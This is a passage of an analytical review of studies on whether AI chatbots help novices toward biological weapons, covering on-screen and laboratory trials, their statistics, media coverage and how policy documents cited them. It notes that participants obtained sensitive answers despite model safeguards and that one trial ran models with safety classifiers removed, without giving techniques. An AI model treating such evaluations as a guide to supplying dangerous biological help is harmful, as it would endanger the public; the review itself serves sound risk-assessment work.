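| A biological programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Models gave participants no advantage on the long design task. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect this removed the need to search for the right source, leaving participants only to read it. If they are right, much of the models' advantage on other tasks came from finding and summarising material that novices would have struggled to locate. However, only about 15 people did this task, and the instructions accidentally left out one required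 section, so the result is only suggestive.

The virology result needs a different caution because the VCT leaves out questions that a web search can answer. Novices with only a web search were therefore bound to do badly, and their score of 5.1 percent is not far from what guessing would produce. The gap of more than 22 points is real, but it would probably be smaller on searchable questions.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

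According to the abstract, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The body of the paper shows that 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is not the same as a ratio of accuracies. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*)

The control accuracy was about 5 percent, which gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives

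0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18 percent

This agrees with the paper's statement that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, making them about three and a half times as accurate. Applying the confidence interval to the same 5 percent gives a range of about 12 to 27 percent for accuracy with models.

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracy rates here because the control group gave few correct answers, but the two diverge quickly as tasks get easier. If half of the control answers had been correct, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise from 50 to 81 percent, a factor of 1.6. Applying "four times more accurate" to an easier task would therefore greatly overestimate the effect.

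Even the corrected ratio only compares how well novices answered questions. It doesn't mean that a novice with a model is three or four times as likely to make a pathogen, or that the number of capable attackers has grown by that factor. Novices with models still got more than four out of five questions wrong.

The written results also come from only ten people, who produced several hundred answers in total. The study compared each person with themselves, which is much more reliable than comparing two groups of five. But most of the ten were in-person staff, and some participants in the study had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. A larger sample of ordinary chatbot users might have gained less.

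### Novices ahead of experts, models ahead of novices

Four of the written sets had scores from experts, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7 percent on the VCT, against 22.2 for the experts, and 41.3 percent on the pathogen test, against 31.0. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3.

On the VCT and the other two tests with published figures, novices had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had at most half an hour and no model. The result supports the claim that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore a specialist with less time and no model. It offers little evidence on whether a model makes the specialist's training redundant, because no specialists used one.

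On most question sets, the best model alone did better than novices using models. It scored 49.2 percent on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, it scored 60.5 percent and the novices scored 42.2 percent. The novices evidently failed to use much of the models' ability because they asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

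Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8 percent, and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models can achieve more together on open-ended problems. But there were only 18 questions, so 27.8 percent corresponds to five correct answers. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

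Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100 percent confident, those using models scored about 45 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored about 35 percent. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because they can waste a week of work.

The abstract's weakest claim is that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Software searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, and 89.6 percent is the share in which it found none. A person who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. The share also can't be a simple count of people. Together with the other percentages in the same column, it fits 69 out of 77 but no total of 57 or less, and the study had only 57 participants. Some people were probably counted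 several times, perhaps once for each set of tasks. The higher scores are better evidence that safeguards did not stop models from helping with this kind of question.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory trial arose from doubts about what scores like these mean in practice. In a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, a member of the trial's team recalls that even after o3's success on the VCT, nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

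Hong and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Active Site, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some of the theory. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

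Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials that could not combine into anything dangerous. The first task was accurate pipetting. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the final task was measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out what to do, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

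The design avoids many of the weaknesses of earlier studies. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and the full analysis plan before they learned who had used models. The people who judged the samples also did not know who had used them. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before they knew who was in which group. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests, so the trial tested help with few restrictions.

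### Four people against five

Four of the 77 model users completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 people in the control group, who used the internet alone (6.6 percent). One more success among the model users would have made the rates practically equal. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

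The interval is so wide because of a floor effect. When a task is so hard that nearly everybody fails, two groups will look alike even if one has received useful help. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the model users to finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Since five people in the control group finished, at least 13 model users would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

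After the trial, the researchers calculated what effects it could have detected at the success rates they saw. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent. The null result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but poor evidence against a doubling of the odds.

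In the companion survey by Parry and colleagues, specialists and superforecasters also overestimated the novices, expecting 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of the model users to complete the sequence. They overestimated how much models would help and underestimated how hard the work would be for both groups.

### The results by task

The paper reports differences and ratios for each task, from which the number of successes follows:

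| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio of rates | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 | 0.290 |

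Model users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. A literature review posted on an online forum in 2026 nevertheless states that models significantly improved performance on this task. The trial paper's discussion section may explain this reading, because it says that access to models "did improve cell culture performance", although the results section reports no significant difference in success on any task among all participants.

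Model users did significantly better at growing cells in a smaller comparison, limited to the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of the 64 people in each group, 51 succeeded with models and 40 without (p = 0.025). Excluding people who dropped out after random assignment can make groups less comparable, though here almost equal numbers left each group. The test was also one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold. Correcting for the four tasks that the researchers tested separately would require a p-value below 0.0125. They decided against a correction because each task measures a different skill. That is defensible, but it makes a false positive more likely.

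The evidence is stronger on speed. Counting all participants, model users grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), and the model users who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. This gives some support, for one task only, to the hackathon organisers' argument that chatbots are dangerous partly because they save time.

Assembling DNA went differently because it depended on exact details. Models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice has little chance of spotting. Participants who used the models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups took about equally long to request the right ones.

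More than half of the control group managed to grow cells within eight weeks with no teacher and no chatbot, which may be the most surprising result in the paper. Growing cells is a standard example of tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy, and people usually learn it from a colleague. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video apparently conveys some of what biologists call tacit knowledge quite well, which makes that knowledge a weaker barrier whether or not AI models improve.

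### The later estimate of 1.4

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. It treats the effects of models on different tasks as related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the others. It also allows for some participants being more skilful at every task. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

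For a typical task of this kind, the analysis estimates that models multiply the success rate by 1.42. Under its assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 percent probability that it is above 1. The upper limit is coincidentally the same as that of the earlier confidence interval, which was for finishing the whole core sequence. Models most likely provide a modest benefit, but it is still quite possible that they provide none.

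The paper suggests that this result can help to ground policy because it probably excludes effects above 2.6. But that limit applies to the average task. If someone has to complete three tasks in a row, and a model raises the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.42 independently, it raises the chance of completing all three by

1.42³ ≈ 2.9

The trial showed no evidence that gains build up in this way. The same analysis estimated a factor of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real project would have more steps, and nobody knows how the gains would combine over them.

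The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of model users than of other participants. These comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they largely count the same people repeatedly. A separate analysis put the probability that models helped people to get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The data therefore lean towards some benefit throughout. The abstract's conclusion that models "did not substantially increase" completion is slightly too firm, since the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, but the abstract also reports the modest benefit and its uncertainty.

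The trial took place in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Someone working alone would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the tasks, and the trial did not test how much a model would help with either.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Before this trial, the public evidence from laboratories came from groups of ten people or fewer, or from short exercises. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Their three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a harmless protein.

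Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least three of them in the model group about 26 percent of the time, so what a newspaper could truthfully call a threefold improvement may be due to chance. After a second attempt, four of the five model users had succeeded. The paper gives a final total of three for the control group, but it describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second.

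An expert also helped participants who got stuck. This kept the exercise moving but makes the success rates hard to interpret as a measure of what people can do alone. The observations are more useful. In practice runs, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

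Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2025 was even smaller, with eight participants. If four of them used a model and four did not, the result could have been statistically significant only if all four model users succeeded and everyone else failed. A pilot of this size can show whether an experiment is feasible, but no result from it could have settled whether Claude helps novices.

In December 2025, Transformer reported findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, under a headline about dangerous laboratory work becoming accessible to novices. Hong and colleagues list the institute's report among the hands-on studies that were small, short or both. Such studies can show that novices with a model manage particular laboratory tasks, but "dangerous lab work" suggests much more than that. In the larger trial, published two months later, about 95 percent of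 participants who used a model failed to complete a harmless version of the work in eight weeks.

### How the results were reported

Transformer took a different tone in its February overview of the debate. It reported that only 5 to 7 percent of either group had completed the core tasks, that models had not significantly helped, and that participants had often found YouTube more useful. This was correct, but it left out the estimate of 1.4 and the trial's low power, so readers could easily take "didn't significantly help" to mean "didn't help". It also presented the choice as a model or the internet, although the model users had both.

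Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* presented the same null result as a success for the models. The 69 percent figure is accurate, but the headline omits the 55 percent of novices who succeeded without a model, and so implies that the models accounted for all of the novices' success. The article itself does report no significant overall improvement. The trial's abstract would have supported at least two other headlines, one saying that models made no difference and one reporting a 40 percent improvement, but these would have misled readers in opposite directions.

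The on-screen trial, by Zhang and colleagues, had a simpler message, stated more strongly. Scale AI's web summary of the study describes "a substantial narrowing of the barrier to expert-level biological knowledge", which is fair if read as a claim about knowledge alone. In the paper's discussion section, Zhang and colleagues go further. They suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", and say that people with little experience can now perform tasks that once took years of training. But they tested no physical skills, and a few paragraphs later they call the effect in a real laboratory an urgent open question. The paper's title is more careful than the discussion, limiting the result to tasks "in silico", or on a computer.

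The on-screen result is also easier to put in a headline than the laboratory result. "4.16 times more accurate" is short and sounds complete. Few editors would print the better summary of the laboratory result: "Probably a modest benefit, which the trial was too small to confirm."

### Why both results can be right

The age of the models explains little of the difference, because both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards cannot explain it either. Novices benefited little in the laboratory trial, even with the safety classifiers switched off, and benefited greatly in the on-screen trial with safeguards in place. If refusals had been the main obstacle, the laboratory trial should have shown the larger benefit.

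Time is a more likely explanation. On screen, people had to answer most questions within an hour and a half, and a model could supply in seconds answers that a search might never find. In the laboratory, they had up to 156 hours over eight weeks. A patient person can find a great deal with a search engine in that time, so a model's speed matters less. This explanation would fit the results for growing cells, where the clearest advantage was speed.

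The other likely reason is that knowledge is only part of laboratory work. Suppose a novice must both know what to do and carry it out correctly. If a model raises the chance of knowing from 20 to 60 percent, but only one person in ten can do the work, the success rate rises from 2 to 6 percent. In groups the size of those in the trial, about one or two people would succeed without the model and four or five with it. A trial of 153 people would usually fail to detect that difference, even though the success rate tripled.

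Skill in using models limited novices both on screen and in the laboratory, though in different ways. On screen, people would often have scored higher by accepting the best model's answer. Laboratory work had no finished answer to accept, and 40 percent of the model users there never uploaded an image for analysis, even though many laboratory problems are visible. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users became less convinced that models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

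Neither result necessarily applies to newer models. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), based on interviews with 16 people who have run such trials, reports that rapid changes in AI systems repeatedly conflict with the standard assumptions of a controlled trial. This problem arose during both trials. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for the on-screen trial, and participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left. Better models could prevent the errors that held people back in assembling DNA. They would help less with poor manual skills, unless they also became better at demonstrating techniques or at watching someone work.

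### What the trials mean for earlier claims

The on-screen trial indicates that, for difficult biology questions, the chatbots of 2025 offered help that a search engine did not, contrary to the early sceptics' view. It does not overturn the null results from RAND and OpenAI, because those studies used models about two years older and different written tasks.

The laboratory trial counts most against claims that models could already take untrained people through the practical work. In April 2025, TIME wrote that people with bad intentions could now have models walk them through creating viruses. The trial used the same generation of models, and 73 of the 77 participants who used them did not complete the harmless equivalent. Brent and McKelvey's claim that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons was based on even older models. Four model users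 did succeed, so the claim is not false for everyone, but slightly more people succeeded without a model. The estimated factor of 1.4 per task also does not support Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that models increase the risk "by orders of magnitude".

Amodei's 2023 forecast that models might "fill in all the missing pieces" by 2025 or 2026 had not come true for these novices by August 2025. The forecast's deadline was still almost a year away, and no comparable trial has tested the models released in that time. The trial's results fit fairly well with Yann LeCun's 2023 objection that the hard laboratory work would remain.

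Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 was a precaution, and the company had said only that it could not rule out significant help to novices. The laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, did not rule that out either. The factor of up to 2.62 for a laboratory task is not comparable with the company's threshold of 2.8, which applied to scores for written plans.

How much a larger effect would matter is disputed. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues estimated that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, evidently because they saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. Their estimates of the risk moved much closer together once they knew the trial's results and one another's forecasts. There had been so little evidence before that even an inconclusive trial could narrow their disagreement.

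### Trials still missing

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published randomised laboratory trial with models released in 2026. Transformer reported in February that the leading developers were investing in laboratory trials, but that it was unclear whether competing companies would run them carefully enough to learn much.

There also appears to be no published laboratory trial with trained scientists, although many biosecurity specialists worry more about them than about novices. Hong and colleagues mention recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped researchers work faster, and suggest that experts gain more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. That is plausible, but demonstrations do not measure whether experts gain more.

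A trial with scientists would need different tasks. Most of them could grow cells or assemble DNA without help, so both groups would succeed and any benefit from AI would be hidden, as it can be when both groups fail. Researchers would have to choose tasks that are new to the participants, or measure completion times and failed attempts. They would also need harmless tasks that are hard enough for an expert, which are difficult to find when the skill being tested is the ability to make something dangerous.

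## How policy documents used the studies

American legislators began citing evidence on chatbots and biological weapons in June 2023, two years before Active Site's novices started laboratory work. On 22 June, 16 days after the MIT classroom paper came out, Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI. They wrote that AI "could help create chemical and biological weapons" in the letter, which Senator Markey's office released (2023). In a footnote, they cited the classroom exercise, a paper on language models doing scientific research, and a news story about an AI system that proposed possible chemical weapons.

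The senators' wording, "could help", matched the evidence and was milder than the paper's abstract, which predicted that chatbots "will make" pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them. The claim took up half a sentence of a five-page letter, most of which concerned matters such as scams, deepfakes, energy use and the treatment of data workers. None of the 13 questions for investigators mentioned biological weapons, although the last covered risks "up to human extinction". Next TV's *Citing Potential Human Extinction, Senators Seek Artificial Intelligence Inquiry* took its headline from that question and did not mention biological weapons.

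### From "could help" to "can help"

Less than four weeks later, Markey and Senator Ted Budd introduced two bills. One would require the health secretary to prepare a strategy for public health threats from AI, and the other would require federal risk assessments and a report to Congress. According to Senator Markey's office (2023), endorsers of the risk assessment bill included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Federation of American Scientists.

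By then the description of the exercise had become firmer, as these passages show:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Summary of the MIT paper | AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release viruses" |
| Senators' letter, June 2023 | AI "could help create chemical and biological weapons" |
| Budd's press release on the bills | Chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses highlighted as pandemic threats" |
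| Heinrich Böll Foundation article | Students "showed they could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour" |

The press release from Senator Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, repeats several phrases from the paper's summary but presents the paper's warning as a finding. It also adds the word "develop", although no participant developed anything. It describes the study as "conducted by students", but the students were the participants, and Esvelt conceived it. The last passage in the table, from the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, contradicts Soice and colleagues, who admitted that chatbots could not yet take non-experts through the process.

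The bills themselves asked for little more than planning and further study. The evidence supported that much, even though the press release overstated it.

### An audit of the footnotes

In November 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, published *Propaganda or Science*, an audit of the evidence behind one influential policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). They argued that for some powerful models likely to appear soon, the risks of publishing the weights might outweigh the benefits. They discussed biological weapons as one of several dangers, along with cyberattacks, propaganda and surveillance.

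The blogger 1a3orn followed every citation in the paper that concerned biological risk and asked whether the source shows that a model provides something people could not easily get elsewhere, and whether it shows that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The second question matters because the main obstacle may be something else. 1a3orn compared this to nuclear weapons, where controlling access to refined uranium does more good than censoring physics textbooks.

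The policy documents cited some papers only as background. Two papers described AI systems that could plan or carry out chemical procedures, but experts had built much of their own knowledge into them, in one case through 17 specialised tools. 1a3orn argued that anyone able to assemble such a system probably would not need the language model.

Other citations led to documents from AI companies. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as showing that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The blogger 1a3orn found that OpenAI had described compounds that were publicly available online, which if anything suggests that GPT-4 added little to what was already on the internet. Seger and colleagues also mentioned a tester who had used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and have it delivered to their home. According to 1a3orn, the tester had given the model several chemistry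 tools, and the chemicals it ordered resembled a cancer drug.

The best evidence 1a3orn found was Anthropic's statements about its 2023 tests, which counted as "more than zero" evidence but which outsiders could not check. Seger and colleagues wrote that these tests had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks" in Claude 2, but elsewhere in the paper they quoted Anthropic's judgement that the effects were "likely small today". A reader who saw only the first passage would get a much more alarming impression than Anthropic had given.

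Apart from the company material, 1a3orn concluded, the evidence ultimately rested on "a single extremely questionable 'experiment' without a control group", the MIT exercise.

### Following one claim to its source

One of the paper's claims shows how this happened.

1. Seger and colleagues wrote that AI models may "reduce the human expertise required" for dangerous biological research. They gave two references.
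2. The first reference is an overview of AI and biological misuse that contains no experiment. According to 1a3orn, it makes four arguments about chatbots, one of which is little more than a mention of the MIT exercise. It leaves open whether chatbots teach dangerous topics better than search engines do, and calls the risks "still largely speculative".
3. The second reference is the MIT exercise, which had no comparison group.
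4. In the next paragraph, Seger and colleagues cited the Markey and Budd risk assessment bill as a sign that legislators were beginning to take the threat seriously.
5. Budd's office had justified that bill with two studies. One concerned chemical weapons, and the other was the MIT exercise.

An overview, a study and a bill had only one experiment behind them, which took one hour in a classroom, but a reader could easily count them as three separate reasons for concern about biology.

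The effect of such double counting can be large. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that chatbots make biological attacks easier, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader also believes that an alarming study is three times as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false. One study then raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. Counting the same study three times raises them to

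3³ × 1/4 = 27/4

or 87 percent. For the MIT exercise, even the factor of three is too generous. The students would have obtained much the same answers from the chatbots whether or not a search engine could have supplied them, so on the question of uplift the factor should be close to one.

The audit was right about this chain, but its verdict that the paper offered "an illusion of evidence" was too sweeping. The case against publishing weights also depends on users being able to remove a model's safeguards and developers being unable to recall a published model. Neither point comes from the classroom exercise, and the hackathon with the retrained Llama 2 provided good evidence for the first.

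1a3orn also suspected that money had shaped the research. The foundation Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, where two of the exercise's authors worked, the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Seger worked, and others in the chain. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation might have wanted "science" just good enough for a footnote, but also offered an innocent explanation in which nobody intended the result. A shared funder is a reason to seek independent replication, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered a conclusion. Commenters pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, which employed a researcher whose work 1a3orn had cited for the opposing view. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could not recall being asked to produce anything like this.

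### Replies about future models

Many replies accepted that the evidence on current models was weak but objected that nobody serious was worried about those models. Seger and colleagues had written in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky or making predictions about the next generation. One co-author nevertheless agreed that the audit made valid criticisms of the biological literature their paper cited.

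1a3orn answered that the paper was inconsistent. Elsewhere in it, Seger and colleagues recommended assuming that "the next generation of foundation models" could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. This was a cautious assumption rather than a firm prediction, but their proposed policies depended on taking it seriously, so the footnote was a weaker defense than it seemed.

One hackathon author, who conceded that the paper needed a search-engine control, also questioned the sceptics' consistency. The audit had suggested that if open models sped up cures for cancer, this could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people. The hackathon author asked why a model good enough to help cure cancer would be useless to someone making a weapon. The comparison also assumed small attacks. A hundred on the scale of 2001 would kill 500 people,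 whereas the main fear was a pandemic that could kill millions.

This is a good objection to a forecast that counts only the benefits of better models, but it doesn't show that the harm would be larger than the benefit. Another commenter noted that paper and electric lighting would also help someone make a weapon, and wanted evidence that AI was more useful for weapons than for work in general. A third thought the right comparison was between attack and defence. That seems the better test, because a technology that helped everyone equally could still be dangerous if one attacker can do damage that thousands of defenders cannot undo. None of the trials described so far measured how much models help defenders.

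The problem of secret evidence was harder to resolve. An employee of SecureBio wrote that some biosecurity researchers had formed their views partly from evidence that was too dangerous to publish, and admitted that anyone who had misread such evidence would still be wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who wanted laws based on secret information had to be "absolutely above reproach" in their reasoning and funding, and should pay critics with access to the information to challenge it. The employee pointed out that governments do legislate on classified intelligence, but another commenter recalled that secret information had also supported the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Paying informed critics would have been a practical way to check private claims like Anthropic's without publishing anything hazardous.

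The hackathon paper proposed making developers liable for catastrophes caused with their models and requiring them to insure against that liability. Supporters argued that insurers would charge little if the danger was small, so legislators wouldn't have to estimate it themselves. But insurers would also need an estimate, and the experiments to base one on were missing. 1a3orn expected the insurance requirement to amount to a ban on open models.

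### A duty to test

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to Peppin and colleagues, the order specified biological threats as a focus for testing AI models and set a lower threshold of computing power for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general ones. RAND had published its interim report two weeks earlier and would not publish its final scores for almost three months. The public evidence at the time consisted of demonstrations, expert judgements and forecasts, and none of it showed that AI models gave people more help than the internet already did.

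That was a poor basis for declaring chatbots dangerous, but a duty to test does not require such a declaration. Extending the earlier calculation about precautionary safeguards shows why. As before, *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous and *H* the harm if it is, while *B* is the benefit lost by holding back a harmless one. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected cost of *pH*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. A sensible regulator chooses the smaller of the two. A perfect test would avoid both mistakes, so it is worth paying up to

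min[*pH*, (1 − *p*)*B*]

If *p* is 5 percent, *H* is 100 and *B* is 10, the two costs are 5 and 9.5. The regulator should release the model if no test is available, but should be willing to pay up to 5 for a perfect test first. Holding the model back without a test would make sense only if *p* were above

*B* / (*H* + *B*) = 10/110 ≈ 9 percent

Testing a model is therefore much easier to justify than restricting it, because testing is useful when it is uncertain whether the model is dangerous. The null results that RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024 did not weaken the case for testing, since neither study had enough statistical power to settle that question.

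Tests are imperfect, and a test is useful only if its result could change a decision. Peppin and colleagues warned against "mandating assessments" that lack rigour. They also doubted that computing-power thresholds were a good way to choose which models to test, because small models sometimes match larger ones and developers could easily manipulate the share of biological data that makes a model count as "biological". They thought these thresholds especially impractical for specialised biological tools, which take less computing power to build than general chatbots.

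In a 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote that widely available model weights "could potentially exacerbate" the risk of non-experts using AI to make or obtain biological weapons. The wording fits the evidence, but "could potentially" would fit almost any evidence, so a legislator can't judge from it how likely the danger is.

President Trump later rescinded Biden's order. *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the senator's office, reports that Trump also told the White House science office to revise or replace a 2024 framework on synthetic genetic material, and that it was unclear whether this had happened. The same page describes an open letter in which signatories from several AI companies called for mandatory screening of orders for such material.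 Screening is one of the few policies that both sides of the dispute have reason to support. It makes sense if chatbots greatly expand the number of people who know what to order, and also if the main obstacle has always been access to materials rather than knowledge.

### Reassurance in policy documents

Officials overstated reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence. In January 2024, the month RAND and OpenAI published their null results, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a biological weapon. Its reason, as quoted by Peppin and colleagues, was that models provide no information beyond what is on the internet. Even if that was true at the time, it didn't support such a firm conclusion, because a model can also help by finding, combining and explaining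 public information.

In December 2024 Peppin and colleagues quoted the commission with approval in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review that had treated OpenAI's null result as reassuring. They examined two ways AI might increase the danger: chatbots that provide information and specialised tools that help design biological material. Several of them worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in lighter regulation, though others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

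They found the research on chatbots immature in several respects. Their table lists only four studies in which people used a model, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of them. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving full details of its method. Researchers had concentrated on access to information, an early step, and had hardly examined whether it led to success at later steps. Papers on AI safety also rarely cited the older literature on managing biological risks. These criticisms were fair, and most would apply equally to studies with alarming and reassuring results.

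Like Axios, the table wrongly calls the participants in the MIT exercise undergraduates. Its caption says all the studies with an internet comparison found a "non-significant increase in risk", but RAND's teams with a model scored slightly lower than those without one. The table also omits the randomised trial that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o earlier that year, in which novices with the model passed far more questions than those with only the internet. That was the most alarming result then available from a study of human participants, and including it would have made the review's conclusion harder to defend.

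The paper's closing remarks are more careful. They say that dismissing the possibility of AI increasing the risk "would be irresponsible", and they call biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". The words "a future risk" admit the uncertainty, but four weak studies could not establish that there is no immediate threat.

### What later work has overtaken

Parts of the review by Peppin and colleagues are now out of date. They knew of no empirical study that connected information from chatbots with later steps towards a weapon, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has since provided part of that connection. The review also concluded that models add little to what people can find on the internet, but the trial by Zhang and colleagues showed that this no longer holds for difficult written questions. Peppin and colleagues found few studies of AI help with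 laboratory troubleshooting, a gap that the Virology Capabilities Test began to fill four months later.

The review's description of specialised biological tools as brittle and slow to improve has also aged badly, because researchers have since used AI to create viruses. But those researchers were specialists, which fits the review's view that the danger from such tools came mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

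Their point about practical skill has held up better. They argued that better access to information might not lead to many more successful attacks, because laboratory skills and equipment would remain obstacles. The low success rates in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial support this.

The review by Peppin and colleagues also cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials needed to make a harmful biological agent. Hendrycks and Hiscott's later claim about "orders of magnitude" started from a few hundred skilled virologists. Adding 30,000 skilled people to a starting total of 30,000 would only double it. The two starting figures may refer to different levels of skill, so policy documents should say which one they mean.

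### The same sentence in 2025

On 11 February 2025, Markey and Budd reintroduced the bill on a public health strategy. The announcement from Senator Markey's office, *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), repeats almost word for word the old claim that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses". It does not mention the null results from RAND and OpenAI, although both were a year old by then.

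The release evidently reuses the background section from 2023. It still dates a well-known study of AI and chemical weapons to 2019, although the study appears to be the one from 2022 behind the news story in the senators' original letter. Copying does not fully explain the release's choice of evidence, because a new paragraph cites a Wall Street Journal report from the same month that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had been able to "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack". That report was another demonstration without a comparison group. The senators' staff had therefore looked for or come across newer evidence, and they added an alarming example but no null result.

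They had also missed OpenAI's GPT-4o trial, which would have supported the bill far better than a classroom exercise or a newspaper's conversation with a chatbot. This makes it less likely that they deliberately suppressed inconvenient findings. They may have chosen the weaker evidence simply because a vivid story is easier to find and summarise than a chart in a system card.

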